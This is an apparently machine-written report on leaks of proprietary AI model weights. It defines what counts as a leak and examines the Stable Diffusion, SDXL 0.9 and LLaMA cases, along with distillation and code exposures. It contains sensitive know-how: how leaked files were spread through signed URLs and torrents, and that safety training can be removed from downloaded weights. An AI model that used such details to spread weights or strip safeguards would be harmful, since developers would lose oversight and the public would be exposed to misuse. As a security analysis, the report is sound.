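# Documented leaks of proprietary AI model weights and what they show about security

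## What model weights are and what counts as a leak

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. Anyone who has the weights, the code to run them and suitable hardware can use the model without asking its developer. Many developers therefore keep the weights on their own servers and sell only the model's answers. Since 2022, several developers have still lost control of their weights through approved researchers, a customer's employee, a break-in and their own publishing mistakes.

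A language model converts the user's text to numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, and produces a probability for every possible next fragment of a word. The weights are the values it multiplies by and adds. They start close to random, and training repeatedly adjusts them slightly until the predictions are good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines weights for models of every kind as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs.

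Nobody can write these numbers by hand or work them out from a description of the model. They come from training, which the developer has to pay for. RAND (2024), an American research organization, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs far less. RAND put the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so GPT-4's training budget would buy roughly 16 trillion tokens of output. Someone who gets hold of the weights pays only to run the model.

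Developers save the weights at intervals during training in files called checkpoints. A late checkpoint can be nearly as good as the finished model, so it is worth guarding too.

### From parameters to gigabytes

The size of a weight file follows from two numbers, how many parameters the model has and how many bytes each one takes up:

file size ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. Stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, they take up about 810 gigabytes (GB).

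Quantization shrinks the file by storing each weight with fewer bits, at some cost in the quality of the answers. At 4 bits a parameter takes half a byte, and the same model comes to about 203 GB. Collabnix, a site for software developers, gives these figures for the three sizes of Llama 3.1:

| Parameters | 16 bits each | 8 bits each | 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
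| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 405 GB | 203 GB |

The figures are also the memory a computer needs just to load the model. A common data-center graphics card holds 80 GB, so the largest model needs at least eleven cards at 16 bits and three at 4 bits. The smallest model runs on a decent laptop.

RAND considered the size of model weights some protection against theft. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, take up terabytes (thousands of gigabytes), and a transfer that large is easier to notice or block than the theft of a password. But the protection is limited. Over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second, 810 GB takes about 1.8 hours to copy, or less than half an hour if an insider first quantizes the file to 4 bits. Size also doesn't protect a developer that has given the files to a partner.

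Size matters even less once a copy has leaked, because people can share it by torrent. Users download pieces of the file from one another's computers and pass on the pieces they already have. There is no central copy to delete, so the file stays available as long as a few people keep sharing it.

### What a developer gives up with the files

Developers can let people use a model without giving them the weights. With hosted access, the user sends a request to servers run by the developer or a cloud provider and gets back an answer. A closed-weight model is one that the public can use only this way, because the developer does not offer its weights for download.

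In a gated release, the developer gives the weights only to applicants who accept a license and whom it approves. The cloud company Vultr, for example, tells customers who want Llama 3.1 405B that they must accept Meta's license on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and request access. Early-access customers, who get a model before its general release, either use it on the developer's servers or receive files to run on their own. Gating lets the developer choose who gets the first copies, but the developer then relies on the recipients to keep to the terms they accepted.

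When a developer hosts its model, every request passes through its machines, so it can watch for misuse and cut off the people responsible. The Fortune article *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in a campaign to infiltrate roughly 30 organizations. Once Anthropic noticed, it spent ten days investigating, banned the accounts and notified the organizations affected. Monitoring had not prevented the campaign, which was already under way, but hosting the model allowed Anthropic to ban the accounts.

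Someone with leaked weights can run the model on private hardware without an account, and the developer sees neither the requests nor the answers. At that point, RAND wrote, "abusing the model without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible." The holder needs computing power and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), but RAND thought an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

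The developer also can't fix a leaked copy. When it repairs a fault in a hosted model, every user gets the repaired version with the next request. A leaked checkpoint keeps its faults, and whoever holds it can deliberately add new ones. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists safeguards that are "relatively easy to remove" among the reasons for international concern about downloadable models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), people have retrained many of these models specifically to perform harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards.

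The developer also cannot withdraw the model. An owner can switch off a hosted model, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes published weights as having "no undo button". That phrase refers to models published on purpose, but the reasoning also applies to leaks, since a file works the same however it got out. A leak to one identifiable person is a partial exception, because the developer can demand that the person delete the copy, and can sue. Even then, the developer has no sure way to check that no other copy exists.

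### Three conditions for a weight leak

A weight leak has taken place when all of the following are true:

1. Someone has a usable copy of the weights.
2. The copy is outside the developer's control.
3. The developer had not authorized the copy's spread at the time it happened.

A copy is usable if a person with the right hardware could run it. An encrypted file without its key is not usable, and neither is a fragment with half the layers missing. A quantized copy is usable because the model still works, though somewhat less well.

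Control means the practical ability to delete a copy of the weights or stop its use. People who get into a hosted model without permission, as some did with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, break its access rules, but the weights stay where they were and the developer can cut off their access.

The authorization condition decides most real cases. A researcher who downloads a model through a gated release holds a copy outside the developer's control, but this is not a leak, because the developer agreed to it. If the researcher then posts the file publicly, it becomes a leak. The words "at the time" matter because developers change their plans. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023 and the company later published those of its successors, as VentureBeat recounted, but that decision did not authorize the earlier spread. An upload by a company's own staff before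 the planned release date is also a leak. If the company meant to publish the model and regretted it afterwards, that was a release.

A later public release does affect whether the file is worth guarding. RAND saw no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, goes further by exempting a model from its security commitment if the public can already download at least one more capable model. A serious leak can therefore matter little two years later.

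### Losses that are not weight leaks

News reports use "leak" and "theft" for much more than weights. *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, combines Chinese companies' alleged copying of Claude's abilities with Anthropic's accidental publication of some source code. Both events harmed Anthropic, but nobody obtained Claude's weights in either.

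On March 31, 2026, the security researcher Chaofan Shou found a source map in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, a program Anthropic distributes through the public software registry npm, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). A source map links the compressed code that a computer runs to the readable source code that programmers wrote. This one gave access to nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of code, according to The Hacker News (2026). Within hours, people had copied everything to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and denied that there had been a security breach. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its original code in a similar way in February 2025, according to Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (2026).

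Anthropic lost the secrecy of its harness, the software around the model that directs its use of other programs and limits what it does. Competitors could study and imitate it. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, also worried that details of Anthropic's internal systems might help skilled attackers get around its safeguards. The code was usable, outside Anthropic's control and unauthorized, so it would meet the definition of a leak if that definition covered code. But Nolan reported that the code did not include the weights. Someone who rebuilt Claude Code from the files would still have to send each request to Claude on Anthropic's servers or connect another model.

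Losing code is still serious. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, includes harnesses in the know-how that developers need to protect. It argues that some know-how is worth more than any single model because a rival can apply it to successive generations of models. But a rival needs engineers and computing power to exploit know-how, while a weight file is useful at once, which is a good reason to count the two kinds of loss separately.

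Five days before the code came out, Anthropic also accidentally exposed unpublished images, drafts and documents for its website. Its content management system made every upload public unless someone marked it private, and no one had marked some of the files. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, found close to 3,000 unpublished items that anyone with some technical knowledge could retrieve without logging in. They included a plan for a private retreat for chief executives and a draft announcement of a new model, Claude Mythos, in which Anthropic described the model as its most powerful yet and as an unprecedented cybersecurity risk.

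This incident exposed Anthropic's plans. Readers of the draft learned that the model existed and roughly what it could do, but they could not run the model from a description. Anthropic said the material "did not involve our core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data, or security architecture." That is the company's own account, but it is consistent with the web drafts, images, PDFs and audio files that outside reviewers found. If an employee had put a checkpoint in the same storage, the same wrong setting would have leaked actual weights.

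Distillation is the hardest of these cases to classify, because the model's abilities do end up in another model. To distill a model, a developer sends it many questions and trains another model on the answers. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies said the companies had taken billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, often through resellers who hid where the requests came from. They also said Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3.

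PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy had already rejected a similar White House accusation in April as "pure slander". The advisory also contains at least one inconsistency. The agencies date DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it drew on includes GPT-5, which OpenAI didn't release until August 2025. Either the dates or the list must be wrong, which is a reason to treat the details with care but hardly a reason to dismiss the whole charge.

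If the agencies are right about all of it, the American companies lost some of the lead they had gained through research. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But the original weight files stayed where they were. A distilled model has its own weights, which its maker had to train, and it may do well on some tasks and badly on others.

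There is a case for counting distillation as a leak, although the defenses against it have little in common with those against theft of the weights file. RAND's 2024 study covered "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights together, and a company that finds a cheap imitation of its product on sale may not care how it was made. To counter distillation, NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers that suspected distillers receive, and share what they learn with one another. Only someone who still hosts the model can take these steps, and none of them would stop a person from walking out with the file.

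### Leak and theft

Weight theft, the deliberate and unauthorized taking of weights, only partly overlaps with leaking. A theft that gives the thief a working copy is a leak under the three conditions, even if nobody else ever sees the file. Taking only an encrypted copy, without the key, is theft but not a leak.

Many leaks do not involve theft. An employee may upload the wrong file, or a researcher who was allowed to download a model may break an agreement by passing it on. The EU's code of practice similarly lists unauthorized releases, unauthorized access and model theft as distinct sources of risk. They call for different precautions, since checks before publication would catch a mistaken upload but do little to stop an intruder.

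People who leak a model for others to use have to put it where others can find it, so the developer and the public soon hear of it. A government or rival company that steals weights for its own use has strong reason to keep the theft secret. The developer may never notice, or may notice and prefer not to tell anyone.

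## Stable Diffusion and SDXL 0.9: leaks between research preview and public release

Some developers first release a model's weights only to approved researchers and announce that everyone will be able to download them a few weeks later. In a pre-release leak, someone with early access passes the weights on before the public release. This meets all three conditions for a weight leak, since announcing a future release does not authorize anyone to publish the weights early. But the leaker can say that the public was going to get them anyway.

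Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the London company Stability AI, leaked in August 2022 between its research preview and its public release, as did its successor, SDXL 0.9, in the summer of 2023.

Releasing a model in two stages gives developers time to watch for misuse and study possible harms, as Solaiman (2023) explains in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 over nine months in 2019, publishing four versions in order of size. Solaiman estimates that substantial research into a model's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years.

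### Stable Diffusion, August 2022

Stable Diffusion makes pictures from written descriptions. Stability AI developed it with Runway and researchers at LMU Munich. The model file took up only a few gigabytes, and the model ran on a home graphics card with less than 10 GB of memory, so anyone with a good gaming computer could use a leaked copy.

The research stage began on August 10, 2022. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* said that Hugging Face would host the weights for researchers who obtained access, and that a public release would follow "soon". ActuIA, a French trade publication, put the number of researchers at about 1,000. More than 10,000 beta testers were also making 1.7 million images a day, but they used the model through the chat service Discord and never had the weights.

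The researchers' license, a few sentences long, allowed them to use the weights only for research and barred them from distributing the weights "directly or indirectly" without the authors' consent. The researchers received three checkpoints, versions 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. According to 80 Level's *Developers of Stable Diffusion Release the AI's Code*, the developers limited access to prevent misuse and harm.

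A thousand people is a lot to trust with a secret. If each of them independently has a probability *p* of sharing the file, the probability that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^1000

With a thousand approved researchers, the model leaks 63% of the time if *p* is one in a thousand, and more than 99% of the time if *p* is one in two hundred. Real researchers don't act independently, and these values of *p* are only illustrations, but a developer that approves a thousand applicants needs nearly all of them to be extremely reliable. Solaiman calls gating unreliable for downloadable models because researchers share within their own circles, where the developer can't see them do it, but still thinks it has some value as a barrier.

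About a week into the research stage, users of the anonymous forum 4chan obtained the Stable Diffusion weights and used them to make pornographic pictures of celebrities. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the leak to August 17, seven days after the research stage began and five days before the public release on August 22. But that entry relies on a single press article, and other accounts from the same autumn put the leak on August 19, which would be only three days before the release.

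Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face, gives a third figure, twelve days from the first hosted release to the leak. But twelve days after August 10 is August 22, the date of the public release. Either Solaiman was counting from an earlier point in the beta test, or the figure is the gap between the two official stages. The best estimate is that the leak came three to five days before the public release.

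The leaked file was probably one of the three research checkpoints, and the best guess is version 1.3, the newest. Neither ActuIA nor the AI Incident Database names the version or the person who shared it. An approved researcher most likely leaked it, but people at Stability AI and its partners must have had the files too.

Stability AI did not mention the leak when it released the model to the public. In *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the company wrote that it had been "working hard to ensure a safe and ethical release" over the previous weeks. It is unclear whether the leak sped up the release. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator*, written the week after the research stage began, reported that Stability AI expected to publish "in the coming weeks". The release came within days, but the company had never announced a date, so there is no planned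 date to compare it with.

The public got a slightly different package from the one researchers had. *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (Esser, 2022) replaced the research terms with a license that allowed commercial use and redistribution but prohibited uses such as harassing people or exploiting minors. The developers also added version 1.4 of the model, a filter for explicit images, and code that put an invisible watermark in each picture so that others could identify it as machine-made. Versions 1.3 and 1.4 both started from version 1.2, with 195,000 and 225,000 further training steps respectively, so anyone with a leaked copy of 1.3 had very nearly the final model.

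A developer's claim that a model was leaked does not prove that it was, as a dispute over the next version shows. Runway published version 1.5 itself, and Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down as a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face staff wrote in *Report: Legal issue(s)* that they did not know what agreements the two companies had, and they closed the case after Stability AI's lawyers withdrew the request. There is little reason to count version 1.5 as a leak, since Runway had helped build the model and Stability AI dropped its objection.

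### SDXL 0.9, summer 2023

SDXL 0.9 was a much larger image generator that worked in two steps. A base model with 3.5 billion parameters made the picture, and a second model, the refiner, added finer detail. Together they had 6.6 billion parameters. Stability AI announced SDXL 0.9 in June 2023, and the public could use it immediately through the company's ClipDrop website. Customers could connect their own programs to it a few days later, from June 26.

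Researchers who wanted the weights had to apply through Hugging Face, logging in with an academic email address. Stability AI said the research preview would last for a limited period, "to collect feedback and fully refine the model". It aimed to release version 1.0 publicly in mid-July but warned that the timing might change.

Stability AI set much stricter terms this time. Its *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement* gave each researcher a personal license and barred them from distributing, publishing or hosting the weights, or anything made from them, without written consent. Anyone who broke the terms automatically lost the license and had to cover the company's resulting legal costs. But losing the license did not delete the file from anyone's computer, and people who downloaded a leaked copy had never signed the agreement.

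Someone shared the weights anyway, and they spread as a 91.3 GB torrent. It probably contained the same weights several times over in different formats, since 6.6 billion parameters take up only about 26 GB at 32 bits (4 bytes) per parameter, or 13 GB at 16 bits. The announcement had said that the model would run on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, so once again ordinary users could run a leaked copy.

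Stability AI published version 1.0 on July 26, a week and a half later than planned. Approved researchers had received version 0.9 between 31 and 36 days earlier, depending on the exact day of the announcement. The leak happened during that period, so unapproved users got the weights at most about five weeks before the public release.

A Hugging Face staff member, multimodalart, told one user in *Report: Legal issue(s)* that the company had asked the site to have users delete their copies. Joe Penna of Stability AI took a lighter tone with people who had been trying 0.9. On the day 1.0 was released, he joined a Reddit thread started by the user lashman and predicted that people would soon post comparisons in which 0.9 looked better. He suggested replying that "1.0 was designed to be easier to finetune."

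### What an early leak costs

The harm attributable to a pre-release leak is the harm that would have been avoided if everyone had waited for the official release. For Stable Diffusion, that harm looks small. The celebrities in the 4chan pictures suffered real harm, but the same users could have made the same pictures a few days later with the official version.

The leaked copy lacked the new filter, the invisible mark and the new license, but none of these would have stopped a determined user. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) note that anyone who downloaded the official release could switch the filter off, and that a developer has practically no way to enforce terms of use on a model people run at home. They also found no public report that Stability AI had tested the model for its ability to make sexual images of real people without consent. A user in lashman's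 thread pointed out that the supplied code, not the model, added the similar mark in SDXL, so images made by running the weights in other software would not carry it.

Most of the later abuse therefore traces back to the official release. Kamachee and colleagues write that within months, online communities had formed to make sexual deepfakes, and new tools such as DreamBooth let users teach the model a particular person's face from three to five photographs. OpenAI had kept its comparable model, DALL-E 2, on its own servers, and the same researchers know of no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make such deepfakes. Stability AI gave up that control by publishing the weights on August 22, which it would have done with or without a leak.

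The argument is weaker for testing time. Stability AI left only twelve days between the research stage and the public release, already less than the several weeks Solaiman considers normal for serious research. A leak three to five days before the end cut that time by between a quarter and two-fifths. Researchers could keep testing after the leak, but their findings could no longer protect people from those who already had the file.

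The SDXL 0.9 leak did less harm in this respect, because Stability AI did not need secrecy to measure image quality. Penna said that users had cast hundreds of thousands of votes in blind comparisons of the new model. The company could run these comparisons on its hosted services even if copies were circulating. It also missed its mid-July target for version 1.0, which is some evidence that the leak did not push it into releasing that version before it was ready.

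Even after the leak, not all the software for these models was ready on release day. Many users in lashman's thread ran their models through a program called Automatic1111, which could not yet use the refiner properly. The base model is supposed to pass an unfinished picture, still in compressed numerical form, to the refiner to complete. In one setup that a user recommended, the base model did steps 1 to 17 and the refiner did steps 18 to 20. Automatic1111 users had to let the base model finish the picture, switch models by hand and feed the picture back in, which lost some of the information. ComfyUI, a rival program, could already do the handover correctly, and one user had a set of instructions for it that dated from version 0.9.

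The leak is a poor explanation for the patchy support, because programmers who had version 0.9 early had more time to prepare for 1.0, and the gaps remained anyway. Early users also did some useful testing. Several reported that 0.9 ran on cards with 6 GB of memory, below the official minimum, and one had generated an image on a 2 GB card in nearly two hours. Some of these users may have been approved researchers, but it's impossible to tell from the thread.

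The effort spent on add-ons for 0.9 was more clearly wasted. Hobbyists adapt image models to a style or subject by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights used alongside the original ones. Version 1.0 had a new base model and a new refiner, so anyone who had trained an adapter for 0.9 had to test it again and perhaps start over. Hugging Face lists ten adapters and one retrained model based on the 0.9 base model. Source Code Bulgaria also published a model built on 0.9, with a version of the research license attached. These figures leave out work shared elsewhere and include work by researchers with proper access. Still, they suggest that most add-on makers lost little when 1.0 replaced 0.9. Those who had waited for 1.0 got a model that was meant to be easier to adapt.

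A developer whose model leaks during the research stage certainly loses the chance to change its mind about releasing it. That stage is useful partly because it might reveal a reason to delay the release, retrain the model or cancel the release altogether. After a leak, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sites such as Hugging Face can make copies harder for casual users to find, but determined people can still get them elsewhere. The defense that the model was going to be released anyway assumes that the research stage would have found nothing important, which is what the stage was supposed to check.

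Kamachee and colleagues cite 2023 research showing that LAION-5B, the collection of web images used to train Stable Diffusion, included child sexual abuse material. A developer that discovered this during a research stage could have cleaned the data and retrained the model before publishing anything. Stability AI's twelve-day research stage was almost certainly too short for that, even without a leak. A stage of several months might have been long enough, but a leak in the first week would have made the discovery largely useless.

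## LLaMA: how a research release became public within days

Meta announced its language model LLaMA on February 24, 2023. It offered the weights only to researchers it approved, under a license that ruled out commercial use. Within a week, anyone could download them by torrent. Unlike Stability AI, which had already promised to release its weights publicly when they leaked, Meta had not promised a public release.

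### What Meta offered and to whom

LLaMA came in four sizes. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the version with 13 billion parameters beat OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most tests. The largest version was competitive with the best models from Google and DeepMind, which outsiders could not download. Other large models, such as BLOOM and OPT, were already available, but Touvron and colleagues thought none of them matched the best closed models.

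| Model | Parameters | Training text | Weight files | Approximate size at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion tokens | 1 | 13 GB |
| 13B | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion tokens | 2 | 26 GB |
| 33B | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion tokens | 4 | 65 GB |
| 65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion tokens | 8 | 130 GB |

Meta's download folders called the third model 30B, so some accounts of the leak list a 30B model and others a 33B one.

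Meta made only the code for running LLaMA public, although *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) said the company was "publicly releasing" the model. Anyone who wanted the weights had to apply, and Meta would decide case by case among applicants from academia, government, civil society, and industry research laboratories. Meta said this was "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse."

Meta could have kept the weights on its own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. But it argued in the same announcement that restricted access had held back research into why large models produce biased, toxic or false text. Researchers who can only query a hosted model can study its answers but can't look inside it or retrain it as they like.

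Applicants filled in a Google form. According to Meta's project page, *LLaMA*, approved applicants were to paste the signed URL that Meta had emailed them into a short program called download.sh, then run the program. A signed URL is a web address with a built-in permission code. Anyone who has the address can use it to download the file without giving a name or password.

A single address could give access to all the model files. Meta's download program replaced an asterisk in the address with the name of each required file and fetched the files one after another. Users could choose which of the four model sizes to download by editing one line. The program then calculated a checksum, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, for each file and compared it with Meta's list to check that the copy was complete.

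### From 4chan to Meta's own project page

Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* traces the leak to a user called llamanon, who posted a torrent on 4chan's technology board in a long-running thread where people tested chatbots for role-play. The article mentions only the 7B and 65B models, but the torrent contained all four model sizes.

Press accounts disagree about the day of the leak. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates the post to March 3, and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* to Friday, the same day. Analytics India Magazine puts it on Thursday, March 2, at about 9:45 PM IST. In an Indian publication, IST should mean India Standard Time. That would be about 11:15 AM Thursday in New York, so the time difference can't explain why two American outlets wrote Friday.

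The magazine may have mislabeled an American time. If llamanon posted at 9:45 PM on Thursday in New York, it was already Friday in London but still Thursday at Meta's headquarters in California. Either way, the best date for the first post is March 2, six days after the announcement. Only one article supports that date, but no other article gives an hour, a username and a thread. The link probably spread beyond 4chan on Friday.

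On March 3, someone opened a pull request to add the torrent to Meta's LLaMA project on GitHub. A pull request is a change that outsiders can propose to a public project and its owners can accept or reject. Other visitors can read the request, so they could learn about the leaked copy on Meta's own pages whether or not Meta accepted the change.

The pull request was titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently." It was hardly a sincere offer of help, although torrents do save bandwidth. 80 Level's *Meta's AI Language Model LLaMA Gets Leaked* describes it as a request to replace Meta's application form with the torrent, and Analytics India Magazine also took it as a dig at the application process. 80 Level credits Amjad Masad, the head of the software company Replit, with first noticing the leak. A second pull request soon offered a link to another set of weights.

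80 Level treats the person who submitted the pull request as the leaker. That may be right, but anyone who had seen the 4chan thread could have copied the link.

Meta left the first pull request up on GitHub for days. A commenter on Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* pointed this out and asked whether the leak was a publicity stunt. The delay is weak evidence for that, and by then Meta was asking websites to remove copies of the weights, which would be odd if it had wanted them to spread.

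### Shawn Presser and llama-dl

Many people got LLaMA through llama-dl, a download program published by Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher. He had earlier compiled Books3, a collection of books that Meta used to train the model. Reporters sometimes confused llama-dl with the 4chan torrent. When The Verge asked Presser to confirm that the files had come from 4chan, he answered, "I downloaded it from Facebook, actually."

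Presser later posted the whole interview on GitHub under the username shawwn. In it, he describes how he started downloading the torrent from 4chan. The download was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained the signed URL that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently shared it by accident. The URL still worked, and Presser used it to download the weights straight from Meta's servers in about half an hour. He then told everyone on Twitter how to do the same.

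The 4chan torrent therefore led Presser to the weights, but his copy came from Meta. Everyone who used llama-dl also got their copies from Meta at first. The program was an adapted version of Meta's download script with the leaker's address already filled in, and users could get all four models with one command.

Meta closed the link within about two hours. Presser (2023) noted the closure at 2:43 AM US Central time in an early version of the *llama-dl* project page and promised a replacement. At 3:58 AM he reported that it was ready. He had copied the weights to R2, a Cloudflare storage service that doesn't charge for downloads. Most providers would have charged him a great deal for thousands of downloads of files this size. From then on, users of llama-dl received Presser's copy, so Meta could no longer stop their downloads by closing a link of its own.

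Presser's notes give the time the link went down but not the date. It was most likely early on Sunday, March 5, because the same page quotes the torrent's speed "as of March 4" and Presser recalled being at a party when it happened. If so, Meta's server had been serving the weights to anyone with the leaker's address for more than two and a half days after the 4chan post. Meta acted only after Presser publicized the address, so until then it either hadn't noticed the address inside the torrent or hadn't got round to disabling it.

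llama-dl also provided good evidence that the torrent was genuine. Presser opened the torrent in a file-sharing program and pointed it at the files he had downloaded from Meta. Such programs check each piece of a file against fingerprints stored in the torrent, and download any piece that doesn't match. This one found nothing to download and immediately began sharing the files with others, so the two sets were identical.

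Their size also fits. A later version of the page, which Presser posted as shawwn, gives the total as 235,164,838,073 bytes, or about 235 GB. At 2 bytes per parameter, the four models should come to:

2 × (6.7 + 13.0 + 32.5 + 65.2) ≈ 235 GB

Presser knew he was taking a legal risk. He wrote that knowingly using a private link meant for someone else might be illegal, but he expected Meta not to sue, because lawsuits would hurt its reputation among AI researchers. He also argued that his opinion of the leak hardly mattered, since the torrent was staying up and determined hackers could get the model anyway.

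That is true of determined hackers, but llama-dl was much faster than the torrent and took almost no skill to use, so it also attracted people who were merely curious. Presser's announcement had more than 140,000 views by March 6, and he assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the model as a result. Later that month, Meta had GitHub take llama-dl down.

### Could people run it?

Some early reports overstated how hard the leaked model was to use. *LLaMA drama as Meta's mega language model leaks*, an article in The Register, said the model needed hundreds of thousands of gigabytes of storage, but all four models together would fit on an ordinary 256 GB drive.

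Memory was a more serious obstacle. Meta's code split the 65B model across eight graphics cards, and Stella Biderman, director of the nonprofit AI lab EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people did not own the hardware to run it. Quantization helped almost at once by reducing the weights to about 65 GB at 8 bits per parameter. By the morning of March 5, a Hacker News user was running the 65B model on a single rented A100, a data-center card with 80 GB of memory, for $1.50 an hour. Analytics India Magazine reported that others had LLaMA working on an RTX 3060, a home gaming card.

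These users got a model that had been very expensive to train. Touvron and colleagues estimated that training the 65B model took 2,048 A100 cards about 21 days, or roughly a million card-hours. At the rental price Presser quoted, $2 an hour, that comes to about $2 million, not counting salaries or failed experiments.

The first results were disappointing. Meta had not trained LLaMA to hold a conversation, so it continued whatever text it received. One user who asked about the meaning of life got a rambling reply whose narrator called herself a "very traditional girl." Presser blamed much of the poor quality on the settings in Meta's code, which had no penalty for repetition and let the model pick unlikely words too often. After changing them, he thought LLaMA came close to GPT-3. He based this mostly on how well it wrote about Star Trek, which is a weak test, but his view agreed with Meta's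 published benchmark scores.

The Verge compared the model, which was not a finished product, to an unfurnished apartment block. Casual users could do little with it, so it was less dangerous in their hands. But Meta had not trained it to refuse harmful requests, so skilled users had no such training to remove.

### What Meta said

Meta sent reporters a statement. In the version reported in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, the company said it shared LLaMA for research, as it had shared earlier language models. Meta acknowledged that the model was not open to everyone and that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process," but maintained that its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. The Verge attributes the same words about circumvention to Joelle Pineau, the managing director of Meta AI.

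Meta's careful wording neither confirms nor denies that the weights had leaked, since people can try to get around a process without succeeding. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about whether the files were authentic and where they had come from. It still described its current strategy as the right one several days after that strategy had failed to keep the weights private.

Meta's lawyers were less guarded in a takedown request that Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, made public. They described one user's copy of LLaMA as "an unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties," which would make little sense if the copy were fake. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine-learning engineer, also compared the leaked files with the official ones and told The Verge that they matched. Together with Presser's comparison, this evidence leaves no real doubt that the weights were genuine.

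### Who leaked the files?

The best clue to who leaked the weights is the signed URL in the torrent. Presser thought that Meta generated a separate URL for each approved applicant. If so, Meta could check its records to see who had received the leaked one. Analytics India Magazine wrote that Meta had included the code in the URL specifically to catch leakers. That may be right, but companies routinely use signed URLs to distribute large files, and traceability may have been just a useful side effect.

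The Verge had seen speculation that a Meta employee was responsible for the leak. Presser doubted it because Meta was already emailing links to people outside the company. An employee with internal access would also have had no obvious need for one of those links, so an approved applicant is the more likely source.

But the address is tied to an approved application, and the person Meta approved may not be the one who posted on 4chan. An applicant could have forwarded the email to a colleague, lost control of a mailbox or given a false name on the form. Someone could also have copied an approved researcher's download folder with the address still in it. Meta may know which of these happened, but outsiders can't tell from the torrent.

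*LLaMA INT8 Inference guide* appeared online on March 4 with the words "llamanon here" and a link to the torrent. In it, llamanon explained how to run LLaMA and asked readers to help share the files, and was still editing the page late on March 5, about half a day after Meta closed the leaked link. Anyone can use a name from 4chan, so this may have been someone other than the original poster. If it was the original poster, they do not seem to have worried much about being traced.

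Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, and there is no public sign that Meta sued or otherwise penalized anyone for the original leak. Meta may have acted privately, for instance by barring the applicant from future releases. Presser was much easier to find because he had signed llama-dl with his own name, but Meta publicly targeted the program rather than him.

### Did approval control anything?

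Meta could decide who received a link, but not what recipients did with their complete copies. Vetting applicants individually presumably kept out some unsuitable people, but one unreliable recipient could still give the model to everyone, and LLaMA was public after six days. Stability AI had the same problem with its thousand researchers.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told CyberScoop that the leak left LLaMA "in the worst place of all." Most of the public still couldn't get the model through official channels, while any malicious person who looked could find a leaked copy. On this view, Meta would have done better either to keep the weights to itself or to publish them for everyone.

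Some evidence also suggests that approval would not have prevented misuse even without a leak. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how software engineer Alfredo Ortega turned the 13B model into a Discord chatbot, which users got to produce hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded the model legitimately. If so, strangers misused it through a legitimate copy that he let them use.

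Meta's defenders can reply that the company never expected to control who possessed the files. The approval process and the license determined who could use LLaMA legitimately, and above all kept other companies from building products on it. This would explain why Meta accepted such a simple download system and why it stood by its strategy after the leak.

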